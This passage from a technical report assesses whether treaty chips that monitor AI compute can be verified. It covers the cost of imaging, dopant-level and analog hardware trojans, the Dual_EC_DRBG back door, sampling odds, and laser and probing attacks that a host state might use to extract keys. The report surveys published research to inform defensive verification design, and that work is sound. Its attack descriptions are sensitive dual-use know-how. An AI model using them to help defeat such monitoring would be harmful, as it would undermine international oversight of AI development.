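Microscope time is scarcer. At the speeds that Puschner and colleagues achieved, imaging one layer of this chip would take about 410 hours at 90 nm and 940 hours at 28 nm. If all ten layers took as long, one microscope would need roughly 170 days at 90 nm or 390 days at 28 nm. These totals are too high, because the upper layers have wide wires and need fewer pixels. Inspectors could also delayer several chips to different depths and photograph them in parallel. Gehrmann and colleagues say that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

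Karadağ and colleagues estimate that preparation and imaging equipment costs several million dollars. At an assumed laboratory rate of $100 per microscope hour, imaging the ten layers would cost about $400,000 at 90 nm and $940,000 at 28 nm, before staff time. The 28 nm figure is close to the price of the wafers for a million treaty chips. Governments could afford this for a handful of chips, but not for hundreds.

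These comparisons hold the chip's area constant, which biases them against the finer node, because the same design takes less area there. A 5 mm chip at 28 nm could hold about 38 million cells, far more than a device for hashing and signing needs. At the densities in the Red Team study, a design with 500,000 cells would fill 2.3 mm² at 90 nm and 0.33 mm² at 28 nm. Photographing one layer would take 37 hours at 90 nm and 12 hours at 28 nm.

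Older nodes do not save imaging time for a given design, because cells shrink along with the pixels needed to see them, so each cell needs a similar number of pixels at any node. Older nodes do give clearer pictures, make dust less harmful, and leave technicians more room for error when they remove a layer. These advantages are real but smaller than one would expect from the 25-fold difference in pixels per square millimetre.

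### Infrared pictures through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) uses this to photograph a chip's circuits through its back, with infrared lamps and a digital camera whose infrared filter has been removed. The chip survives and can stay on its circuit board, as long as its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many phone chip packages already do.

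Huang's pictures show details down to about a micrometre, whatever the node. A logic cell at 28 nm is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so he cannot tell one gate from another, but he can count the memory blocks and measure their size to within a few rows. Older nodes help a little. SkyWater's 130 nm cells would be two or three pixels tall in his sharpest picture, which might be enough to see where a cell is but not what it does.

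Huang suggests combining the image with a self-test that mixes the chip's internal state into a checksum. A trojan that faked the right checksum would need extra storage and gates, and enough of them would visibly change the image. By his rough estimate, a few bits of state would force a visible change at 28 nm. He has not tried this on a chip with a real trojan, and he notes that a saboteur might scatter the extra gates to make them harder to see.

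Infrared imaging could still be useful for a treaty because inspectors can use it on the chips that go into service. They could photograph each chip just before sealing it into its module and compare the image with an infrared image of a chip they later took apart. A different piece of silicon or an extra block of memory would be obvious.

### X-rays

X-rays can resolve far smaller features. In ptychography, a narrow, coherent X-ray beam moves across a sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each spot. Software reconstructs an image from these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional model of the wiring.

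Holler and others used this method on a 22 nm chip and resolved details as small as 14.6 nm, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022). *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes scans of a 16 nm chip at the Swiss Light Source, using a related technique with a reported resolution of 19 nm. Even with 2,000 scans, the reconstruction remained ambiguous in the vertical direction, along which the layers are stacked.

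These results show that some chips made on newer nodes can also be inspected. Both chips were more advanced than 28 nm, and the X-rays reached their wiring without anyone removing layers one by one. But *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) notes that ptychography typically needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Huang considers this impractical for ordinary users because a synchrotron is the size of a building. This is less of an obstacle for a treaty, since the United States and China each have several.

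Coverage is a bigger problem, because the sharpest published scans cover regions only tens of micrometres across. Imaging a whole chip 5 mm on a side in squares 40 micrometres across would take more than 15,000 scans and an enormous amount of synchrotron time. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) quotes Puschner and colleagues as saying that X-ray methods seem more promising for the future than delayering but are still at an early stage.

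X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory can so far resolve only older nodes. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The paper describes a laboratory system that can image 160 nm features, about the width of the finest wires on a 130 nm chip. Its new detector is much faster than an earlier one, which needed about 240 hours to scan the same region. Preparing a sample for a tabletop system can stop the chip from working, as happened in the 2022 spectrometer project, although researchers can scan the same sample again.

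For the next few years, a state that wanted to check a whole chip would probably delayer it, which would be more reliable with a mature node. The X-ray results matter more for a later generation of treaty chips. If an X-ray scan could cover a whole chip without damaging it, inspectors could install the same chip they had examined, though they would still need another way to detect doping changes.

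## Alterations that imaging misses and the limits of sampling

A finished chip can match its layout in every photograph and still contain sabotage. The foundry may have changed the doping, which ordinary pictures do not show, or weakened some parts so that they fail early. If someone wrote a back door into the agreed design, a chip that matches the design contains it too. Electrical tests catch some of these changes and can be run on every chip. Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can image only a sample, which works well for detecting changes to a whole production run but poorly for detecting changes to a few chips.

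### Altered doping

Dopants come in two types, n and p, and each part of a transistor needs the right one. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues claimed that a foundry could sabotage a chip by changing only the doping. The wrong type in part of a logic gate can fix the gate's output at one value. The wires and transistor outlines don't change, so photographs of those layers still match the layout file.

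They tried this on a random-number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An outsider should have one chance in 2^128 of guessing its 128-bit output. The altered version held most of the generator's internal bits constant, which raised the saboteur's chance to one in 2^*n*, for any *n* the saboteur chose. If *n* were 32, an ordinary computer could quickly search the roughly four billion possibilities. The output still looked random because the generator encrypts its internal state before producing output. The altered generator passed its own self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from the US standards agency NIST. If a treaty chip drew its signing key from such a generator, the saboteur could work out the key.

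The second target was an encryption circuit with protection against leaking information through its power use. The altered doping created a hidden leak that the saboteur could exploit.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied the next year in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They built a test chip with a commercial-style disguise that relies on the same principle. They then removed its layers down to the contacts, the metal plugs that join the transistors to the wiring, and put it under a scanning electron microscope. The beam charges the contacts, and the charge drains away more easily through some kinds of doping than others, so some contacts look brighter, as their slides show. They could tell apart all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon.

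Becker and colleagues acknowledged that a dedicated setup might reveal doping, but thought it impractical for millions of small transistors. Sugawara and colleagues said it could take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer needs. That may burden treaty inspectors less than the figure suggests, because the Red Team study already took images sharp enough to show individual vias. But that team took its images from the back, so a doping check would probably need another chip, prepared from the top. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform doping images of a whole chip to be extremely costly.

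The reply shows that inspectors can see a change in the type of doping, but it leaves open whether they can see a smaller change in the amount of doping, which could weaken a transistor without stopping it from working.

Altered doping is somewhat easier to detect at larger nodes because the contacts are bigger, but it is no harder to insert, since every process from 180 to 28 nm uses doping masks.

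### Small analog triggers

Most hardware trojans need a trigger so that they stay dormant during tests. A digital trigger that counts rare events takes dozens of gates or more. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) replaces the counter with a tiny analog circuit that gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches and loses it when the switching stops. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, but a program written for the purpose can switch it fast enough to charge the circuit fully, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor.

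Yang and colleagues had the chip made at 65 nm, with the open-source OR1200 processor on a 2.1 mm² die. The attack took up less than 0.08% of the area. That is a loose upper bound, because the trigger in their photograph measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 0.0006% of the die. A digital version needed 91 cells. The analog version worked on all ten chips they tested, from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it.

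The circuit is almost impossible to detect with electrical measurements. In simulation, it draws at most half a microwatt, while the processor draws about 6 milliwatts in standby and up to 24 when busy. It slows the wire it monitors by 1.2 picoseconds, about 0.03% of a clock cycle, which is well within the normal variation between chips.

A microscope should do better, because A2 adds transistors and wires, and its trigger would cover 640 by 200 pixels at 10 nm per pixel. In the Red Team study, the inspectors found all 16 simulated added cells. Inspectors would miss A2 mainly by examining the wrong chip or only part of the right one. They might also miss a subtler change, such as moving two wires closer together so that one disturbs the other. This adds nothing to the image, and comparison software has to tolerate small differences in the edges of wires.

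Transistors at 130 and 180 nm generally leak less current than those at newer nodes, which would make a circuit that stores charge easier to build. But they also vary less from one to the next, so a small disturbance stands out a little more. Visual detection is also easier, for the same reasons as with ordinary cells.

### Parts that fail early

A foundry could also make a chip that works correctly on delivery but fails after a few years. Shiyanovskii and others sped up ageing by changing the concentration of dopants. Becker and colleagues, who cite this earlier work, consider the method of limited use because the saboteur cannot predict when a chip will fail and can usually only make it break down.

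Chip failures could still benefit one side under a treaty. If AI hardware had to shut down whenever verification was unavailable, as the proposed superintelligence agreement would require where assurance is inadequate, a verifying state could shut down its rival's data centres by supplying chips prone to failure, without issuing any order. If the rules let hardware keep running during repairs, the host would benefit instead.

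Running chips at high temperature can help reveal alterations that photographs are unlikely to show. Chipmakers commonly qualify a product by running 231 chips from three production lots at about 125 °C for 1,000 hours, which causes years' worth of wear in six weeks. If 1% of the chips had a defect that showed up under these conditions, the test would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one failure. The parties could repeat the test on chips from every lot.

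Larger nodes probably favour the inspector because their insulating layers are thicker and vary less, which would make early failures easier to notice. But a saboteur who controls the fab's processing steps can weaken parts at any node. Dorschel and colleagues leave such changes out of their analysis, noting that the changes often require more people or visible departures from normal practice. Observers in the factory would have a better chance than a microscopist of noticing those signs.

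### Back doors in the agreed design

Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, writes that attackers tend to prefer the design stage because they need no access to a factory. A flaw in the agreed design code (RTL) passes the equivalence proof, the layout check and the imaging, because these confirm only that the chip matches the design everyone agreed to. Baker and colleagues list checking that a scanned layout matches its design code as an open research problem, but solving it would not help detect a flaw in the code itself.

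The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with the involvement of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. In simplified form, each step works like this:

- The generator computes *sQ* and releases most of it as output.
- It computes *sP* and uses the result as its next secret.

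Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take the output *sQ*, multiply it by *d* and get *dsQ* = *sP*, the next secret. All later output is then predictable. (The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but trying all 65,536 possibilities is easy.)

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points could know *d*. They did not claim that anyone did, and nobody can tell by examining *P* and *Q* whether someone does, since computing *d* from them is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2013 journalists reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew it the following year. The NSA has never confirmed the back door, and no one has published *d*.

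Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2015 it disclosed that an intruder had changed the code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced *Q*. An intruder can therefore take over a back door that someone else built, or create one in a design that allows it.

The NSA also helped design DES, an older encryption standard, and critics suspected a trap in its unexplained tables of numbers. But cryptographers later found that the tables made DES stronger against an attack that was still secret when it was designed. DES's short key was a real weakness, but anyone could see it. Reviewers cannot tell just by looking at unexplained numbers whether they strengthen or weaken a design.

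Automated searches can find some design-stage trojans. Behnam describes UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI, which look for logic that is hardly used in normal operation, because a trojan's trigger usually lies dormant. Later researchers designed trojans that evade VeriTrust and FANCI by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles. These tools would also miss Dual_EC_DRBG, which has no dormant part.

Treaty designers could do better by explaining every number in the design. The constants in SHA-256, a common hash function, come from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, so anyone can recompute them. Where a design needs random constants, each state could commit to a secret value, reveal it later and combine it with the other's. Aarne and Petrie want the parties to justify every design choice to each other, though they think a very suspicious state may accept only a design made jointly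 from the start. Transistor size makes no difference to this kind of back door, though a small, simple design is easier to review.

### Electrical tests on every chip

Chipmakers already test every chip for manufacturing faults. Aarne and Petrie want independent facilities to run the strictest version of these tests on treaty chips.

Functional tests, which feed inputs to the chip and check the outputs, are good at finding sabotage that has no trigger. Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, an attack on Ibex, a small open-source processor. The attack swaps two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, for look-alikes, so that every program runs with full privileges. The swap would be almost invisible under the microscope, but a tester who tried a forbidden operation would discover it at once.

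The same approach could expose the altered random-number generator. Statistical tests on its output are not enough, but if testers can load a known seed and compare the result with a software calculation, fixed internal bits will produce the wrong answer. The designers would have to ensure that this test access can't reveal the chip's real keys.

Dormant triggers are much harder to find. Test software normally generates inputs that exercise every gate in the netlist, which doesn't include a trojan's gates. Behnam describes a method called MERO that repeatedly sets the rarest signals in a design to their unusual values in an attempt to activate a trojan. This makes activation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

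Side-channel tests measure a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions, and usually compare them with those of a "golden chip" that the testers know to be sound. According to Becker and colleagues, these tests typically miss trojans that are more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. In a design of 500,000 cells, the smallest detectable trojan would have roughly 50 to 500 cells, but the A2 trojan is only about the size of one or two cells. A design one-tenth the size would lower the limit to 5 to 50 cells, which is another reason to keep a treaty chip minimal.

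Finding a golden chip is difficult because the surest way to know that a chip is sound is to take it apart, which destroys it. Inspectors could measure each sample chip before imaging it, then keep the measurements as the reference for all the other chips.

Designers can also build sensors into the chip. Becker and colleagues describe circuits that turn parts of the design into oscillators whose frequency shifts if someone has changed them. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes a detector for analog trojans. A foundry that can alter the chip can also alter the sensor, so the sensor's layout needs the closest inspection.

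Dorschel and colleagues recommend combining electrical tests with imaging, and the combination is stronger than either method alone. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off for the saboteur. Doping changes are hard to see but allow only simple triggers, which are easier to set off in tests. More elaborate triggers usually need extra parts, which a microscope can find.

### How much room a layout leaves

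The parties can also make additions harder before production begins. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, built a program called ICAS that examines a finished layout and estimates how many ways a foundry could fit a given trojan into it. It measures three things:

- the unused space where extra components could go
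- how far other wires already surround the security-critical wires and block access to them
- the distance from the free space to those critical wires.

They ran it on more than 60 layouts of three designs, a processor and two accelerators, with existing defences applied. Some defences had no effect, and others reduced the number of openings but left tens to thousands. Filling all the free space with cells whose removal would be detectable is impractical because the wiring becomes too congested. Designers therefore fill the areas around critical circuits first. Trippel and colleagues suggest crowding the critical wires as well.

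Free space alone is a poor measure of safety. The OR1200 layout already used 80% of its area, and Yang and colleagues found it trivial to fit A2 into the rest. They also note that a public specification helps an attacker identify the right wires. This would apply to a treaty chip, whose design would be public. ICAS covers only additions, so a layout with a good score could still be attacked by altering doping or swapping cells.

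The room for extra gates in a given design depends on how much of the die is empty. A larger node does not add room, because the gates grow along with the empty areas. A finer node can leave more of the die empty if the external connections set a minimum die size. If they require at least 1 mm², a 500,000-cell design at 28 nm would leave up to two-thirds of a die that size without logic. On a die 5 mm on a side, nearly 99% would be free. The designers should make the die as small as they can, or use a coarser node so that the design fills it.

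### What a sample can find

If inspectors image a random fraction *p* of the finished chips, each altered chip has a probability of 1 − *p* of being missed. With *n* altered chips, the chance of imaging at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie use *p* = 1/1000 as an example, which gives 63% for 1,000 altered chips. Their footnote calls this the chance that none is sampled, but the formula gives the chance that at least one is. For 10 altered chips, that chance is about 1%.

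Inspectors may examine an altered chip without recognising the alteration. If they recognise each altered chip independently with probability *d*, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. This formula suits misses caused by dust or noise, which differ from chip to chip. It overstates the chance of success when the method cannot detect the change, because examining more copies doesn't help. If *d* is instead the probability that the method can detect the change at all, the chance of success is *d* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*], which never exceeds *d*. The table uses *p* = 1/1000 and *d* = 50%.

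| Altered chips | At least one examined | Detected, if misses are random | Detected, if the method may be blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |

The detection rate depends heavily on which cells the saboteur swaps. Dorschel and colleagues tested their method on the ten most similar cell pairs in each library. At 90 nm, it almost never confused cells except in the closest pair. At 28 nm, it was unreliable for the five closest pairs. At 65 nm, it missed about half the swaps for two of the pairs and at most about a fifth for the other eight. A detection rate of 50% is therefore realistic against a skilled saboteur at some nodes, unless the designers ban the look-alike cells.

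Sampling one chip in a thousand is also expensive, because an order of a million chips means taking apart 1,000. At the microscope speeds of the Red Team study and $100 an hour, imaging ten layers of the 500,000-cell design at 90 nm would cost about $37,000 per chip, or $37 million for the sample, and would take one microscope 42 years. At 28 nm, the sample would cost about $12 million and take one microscope 14 years. Aarne and Petrie would reserve the most expensive steps for a subset of the sample. But if the order contained 1,000 altered chips and inspectors imaged only 20 of the 1,000 sampled, the chance of examining at least one altered chip would fall from 63% to 2%.

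Sampling is far more likely to catch sabotage of the masks. An altered mask affects whole wafers, and fabs usually process wafers in lots of 25. The order of 400 wafers would make up 16 lots, so inspecting one chip from each lot would expose any change that affected every chip in a lot, provided the method could detect it. But a saboteur might alter only one of the roughly 30 copies of a 5 mm chip that fit on a mask. If that mask printed every lot, 16 chips from random positions would have a 42% chance of including an altered one. Inspectors should therefore take samples from different positions on the wafer and record each position.

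A small number of altered chips is more likely to come from someone who secretly makes a few wafers and mixes the chips in later, perhaps at packaging. Inspectors should choose their samples after that point, and nobody in the factory should know in advance which chips the inspectors will take.

### When one altered chip is enough

The number of chips a cheater must compromise depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie consider the case where the module sits on the accelerator and enforces rules. Hiding a large training run would require many compromised devices, while a few might be enough for forbidden fine-tuning and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

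Sampling is nearly useless against a single altered chip. With *n* = 1 the formula reduces to *p*, so a 95% chance of finding the chip would require destroying 95% of the order. Sampling is also a weak deterrent. At a detection probability of 0.1%, the loss from being caught would have to be a thousand times the gain for cheating not to be worthwhile.

Because imaging and sampling can miss an altered chip, the system must limit the harm that one bad chip can do. Each chip should have its own key, because a shared key would let a saboteur who compromised one chip forge reports from all the others. Pairing chips from two blocs in each module also helps, since the saboteur would then need to compromise both chips.

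Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning chips to customers at random. If ten chips in a million are altered and a data centre receives 1,000, the chance that it gets any of them is about 1%. The formula is the same as for sampling, but here the low probability hinders the saboteur. Random assignment is less useful if an altered chip would be valuable in any of a rival's data centres, or if the host can move modules between sites afterwards.

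### Genuine chips that someone swaps later

These calculations describe the chips only at the time of sampling. Someone could replace a genuine chip in transit, in storage or years after installation. Fake parts have passed through supply chains before. According to Becker and colleagues, US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them destined for military and safety-critical systems.

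Aarne and Petrie recommend tamper-evident packaging for shipments between facilities. Infrared photographs taken before and after a journey would not show that a chip had been swapped for a carefully altered copy made from the same masks.

Inspectors could also keep sampling during the treaty. Each year they could remove a random 0.1% of the installed modules, replace them with new ones and take the old chips apart. If a host had swapped 100 chips, the chance of examining at least one of them would be about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. The inspectors would have to remove each module as soon as they announced that they had selected it, or the host could put the genuine chip back first.

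## Physical tampering by the state that hosts the chip

The host could open a genuine chip instead of swapping it, copy the key it needs to forge reports and put the chip back. It could also try to change the chip's behaviour, for instance by making it skip a signature check so that it runs the host's software.

A drawback of mature nodes is that wires large enough for an inspector to photograph are probably also large enough for the host to attack. Attacks that use light have worked on chips from 180 nm down to 20 nm, so a 28 nm treaty chip would be little safer from them than a 180 nm one.

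### Probing and editing the wires

An attacker with a fine needle can touch a wire inside a running chip and read the signal on it, which may include the key. With a focused ion beam, the attacker can also cut wires or deposit new ones, which can disconnect an alarm or bring a buried signal to the surface. Hériveaux says in *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* that the equipment can cost millions of dollars and that getting past a chip's protective shield usually takes many months.

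Larger features should make a chip easier to edit with an ion beam. The beam can make cuts a few tens of nanometres wide, which leaves plenty of room for error between the wires of a 180 nm chip. At 28 nm, where the closest wires are only about 90 nm apart, a slightly misplaced cut damages the neighbouring wire. Hériveaux also says the oldest nodes are the ones where attackers can still bypass shields. But nobody seems to have timed the same edit on an old and a newer chip. The upper wires are also wide even at 28 nm, so an attacker may find a useful signal there.

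### Reading signals with light

Attackers can use infrared light to read a chip through its back, where no wires are in the way. In one method, the attacker varies the supply voltage slightly while scanning a laser across the transistors. The reflection from transistors that are switched on varies with the voltage, and the resulting image shows which bits are 0 and which are 1. Another method warms each memory cell with a laser and measures the change in the chip's current.

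The laser spot is about 1 micrometre across, or roughly 200 nm with a special lens. It can be much larger than a chip's smallest features because it only has to distinguish one stored bit from the next. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes reading bits from chips made at 180, 60 and 20 nm. The table also includes two registers that other researchers attacked with laser pulses.

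| Target | Node | Size of one bit's circuit (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in a microcontroller | 180 nm | 2.5 × 1.9 |
| Register in a reprogrammable chip | 60 nm | about 7 × 9 |
| Register in a test chip | 40 nm | 4 × 2 |
| Register in a test chip | 28 nm | 1.2 × 4.5 |
| Battery-backed key memory | 20 nm | 2.8 × 3.1 |

The key memory on the 20 nm chip has larger cells than the working memory on the 180 nm chip, probably because its designers wanted to limit current leakage. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), which covers an attack on a 60 nm chip, warns that people often wrongly conclude that small nodes are safe because they compare the node's name with the laser's resolution.

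A finer node could help protect dense working memory. An ordinary memory cell at 28 nm covers only about 0.13 square micrometres, so a 1-micrometre spot would cover about six cells, making it harder to target just one. The 2021 experiments did not test cells this small, and the special lens would largely remove this difficulty.

According to *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), optical tools struggle to distinguish individual gates at 7 nm and below, even with a special lens. A treaty chip at that node would be much harder to attack optically than one made at a mature node, but inspectors would also have great difficulty checking it.

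### Reading stored memory

Fuses keep their contents when the power is off, so an attacker can take the chip apart at leisure and photograph them. Bellemare therefore advises against storing a chip's main key in fuses. Small features have not prevented this attack. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) mentions that researchers had already directly imaged the one-time-programmable memory of the RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller from Raspberry Pi.

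An alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts. One version uses ordinary memory cells, which are available at every mature node. Each cell tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, whenever the power comes on. While the chip is off, it holds no stored key to photograph. But the chip must copy the key into registers to use it, and an attacker can read it there with a laser.

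### Inducing faults

A laser pulse frees electric charge in the silicon and can flip a stored bit. *Hardware attacks* (Dutertre, 2018) notes that a 1-micrometre beam covered a single transistor on a 350 nm process but a whole logic gate on a 40 nm process. A pulse might therefore disturb several bits at once on a small node, which would make a precise attack difficult.

In *Laser Fault Injection at the CMOS 28 nm Technology Node*, Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues (2018) used a laser to cause faults in a block of 64 registers. With a 1-micrometre spot, 96 of 136 faults changed exactly one bit and the other 40 changed two. At twice the energy, 69% of the faults still changed a single bit. With a 5-micrometre spot, all faults were single-bit at the lowest energies that caused faults, but only about 30% were at the highest. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* (2016) presents an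 attack that works without such precision, using a beam that covers many gates, and concludes that the latest nodes have no intrinsic protection.

Plin's experiment on the RP2350 is the most relevant to a treaty chip because he attacked a complete set of defences. The chip stores its instruction to disable debugging in eight copies, and the instruction takes effect if at least three are set. But a single register can override it while the chip is running. Plin found two spots, 1.7 micrometres apart, where laser pulses switched on the override bits. This reopened the debugging port, which he used to read a 128-bit test secret. The chip's glitch detectors were at maximum sensitivity throughout. The setup cost about $250,000, and he demonstrated the attack on one chip.

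### What publishing the layout gives away

Plin did not know where the register was and found it by photographing the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch, then scanning the likely area with the laser. The photography took about 11 hours for each of five comparisons. In the 2021 experiments, software located all 256 bits of the 20 nm chip's key after about five hours of imaging and five of computing. If the parties published the treaty chip's layout, the host could skip these searches. That would save a well-equipped state days or perhaps weeks, which seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting both sides check the design.

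The choice of package creates a more direct conflict between inspection and protection from tampering. Attackers did not have to prepare the 20 nm chip because its package left the back of the silicon exposed, and infrared inspection needs the same exposure. Inspectors could seal the chip into its module after photographing it, but they would have to break the seal to repeat the check.

### Defences on the chip

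A shield is a mesh of wires in the top metal layer that raises an alarm if someone cuts it. It uses few transistors but takes up most of a wiring layer, and a process like SkyWater's has only five full layers. The shield protects only the front of the chip. Hériveaux attacked a shielded memory chip from the back with a laser and extracted protected data. An opaque coating on the back, with a circuit to check that it is intact, would block lasers and infrared cameras, but no such protection was ready for mass production in 2021.

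Sensors for light, voltage and clock speed take up little chip area, though the analog ones need redesigning for each foundry. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that bypasses several of them on 28 nm reprogrammable chips. The attack lowers the supply voltage so quickly that the logic stops before the sensors can trigger a response, while the registers keep their contents. The attacker then reads secret bits with a laser or by measuring how the chip's power wiring reflects radio signals. The radio method does not require resolving individual transistors. A treaty module would need alarm circuits with their own protected power supply.

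The choice of process can also help protect a chip against laser attacks. Tests at 28 nm found that chips with an insulating layer under the transistors are less sensitive to laser pulses than ordinary chips. *Sensitivity to Laser Fault Injection* compares the two types and also discusses sensors that detect the current a pulse creates in the silicon. GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process has such a layer, but SMIC's ordinary 28 nm process does not.

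Duplicated logic, which catches faults by doing a calculation twice, needs far more area than the other protections, and larger transistors already make area scarce. Duplicating a whole design would take about seven times as much extra area at 90 nm as at 28 nm. Designers could duplicate only the critical parts, but Plin's result shows how easily they can choose the wrong ones. The RP2350 had eight copies of the stored instruction but no equivalent protection for the register that overrode it. Duplication also does not stop an attacker from reading a key.

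Erasing the key when a sensor detects an intrusion needs little area, but the key has to be stored in memory that the chip can clear quickly. Fuses are a poor choice because burning the remaining ones to scramble the key takes time and power. Battery-backed memory is quicker to clear, but researchers read this type of memory on the 20 nm chip with the main power off, so the battery would have to power the sensors too.

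### The enclosure around the chip

An enclosure uses no chip area and can protect a chip made at any node. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a fine conductor whose electrical properties change if someone drills through the wall. Active sensors can respond within milliseconds but need a battery. A physically unclonable function built into the wall needs no battery, because damaging the wall destroys the key, but it may take seconds to detect the damage.

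Enclosures around accelerators are hard to cool because each accelerator can give off 1,200 watts. A small module on a network cable produces far less heat, so it could sit in a thick metal box with no openings for air or coolant.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. False alarms are a problem for the host too. If vibration or a failing battery erases the key, the module can no longer sign reports, and the host may have to stop using the hardware that the module monitors. The treaty would need a quick replacement procedure, in which inspectors take the old module away and examine it for tampering.

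### One module or every module

The host gains much less from opening one module than from finding a method that works on all of them. If each chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only the link that module monitors, and the host has to repeat the physical work for every other link.

Even with separate keys, later attacks cost less than the first. In the 2021 experiments, researchers trained software to recognise bits in laser images of a chip with known contents. They expected the trained software to work on every chip of the same type, though they did not test it on a second chip. They estimated that a laboratory with the necessary laser microscope would charge about $300 an hour. At that rate, the training images cost about $500 for the 20 nm chip and $52,000 for the hardest test on the 180 nm chip. (The 180 nm test involved far more memory, so the difference says little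 about the nodes.)

A host needs spare chips for this kind of practice. It would have plenty of the version made in its own foundry, but would get the rival's version only inside modules, which is another advantage of putting a chip from each side in every module. The verifying state should therefore count its modules and recover every broken one.

The worst case is a flaw that the host can exploit through the module's ordinary data connection. Exploiting it would require no laboratory and break no seals, and one engineer could attack every module in a day. A host might discover such a flaw while studying a single opened chip. The process node does not affect this risk, which depends on the software and the logic.

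### Guards, seals and surprise inspections

Some proposals rely mainly on protecting the site. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the host will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so every added way of detecting tampering helps the verifying state. MIRI recommends guards from several countries, cameras, motion sensors, tamper-evident parts and unannounced inspections. It suggests setting a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles, whose random pattern inspectors would record at the start and compare on later visits.

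Under this approach, the chip only has to resist attack until someone notices. All the laser attacks require the host to take the module out of service, open it and put it under a microscope. The work on one chip might take only hours once the host has practised, but the host must then make the module look untouched.

Suppose inspectors arrive at random, once every 30 days on average, and check every module. If the host removes one module for three days, the chance of a visit during that time is 1 − *e*^(−3/30), or about 10%. If it removes 100 modules one after another, a visit during one of the absences is almost certain. If it removes all 100 at the same time, the chance is still about 10%. A seal that the host cannot restore is therefore very valuable, because any later visit will reveal the break.

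Petrie and Aarne cite reports that people have defeated some Cold War seals used in nuclear monitoring, but they think tampering with a large share of a data centre's devices would be hard to hide. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. MIRI estimates that the parts for its whole defence would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' cost. That estimate excludes guards and inspectors, and the design comes from three weeks of research with no prototype. MIRI's main concern is data that bypasses the network taps. It expects that protecting the taps themselves will be manageable but does not show how.

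Site security is least convincing against the theft of a single key. A host might bribe a guard or loop a camera feed for a weekend to steal it, and one forged link could then be enough to hide a small but dangerous job. The chip's own defences still matter against that threat, and a finer node would slow circuit editing. To hide larger violations, the host would have to get past the guards, cameras and inspectors many times. It could also expel the inspectors and open the modules freely, but the verifying state would then know that the agreement had broken down.

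## What smart cards, TPMs and hardware security modules show

Banks and governments already give billions of small chips to people who might try to break them. Many of these chips are made on 28 to 90 nm processes, and they store keys and sign messages, as a treaty chip would. They are good evidence that a treaty chip can work on a mature node and resist ordinary criminals, but weaker evidence that it can resist a state. Their security certificates also do not cover the risk of a dishonest manufacturer.

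### The products

A smart card contains a single chip with a processor, memory and encryption circuits. When a customer pays with the card, the chip signs the transaction with a key that never leaves the chip. A secure element is a similar chip inside a phone or another device.

A trusted platform module (TPM) on a computer's motherboard records hashes of the software that the computer loads at start-up. It signs the record on request, so someone elsewhere can check what is running. OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, is a root of trust, which can also stop a computer from starting with unapproved software.

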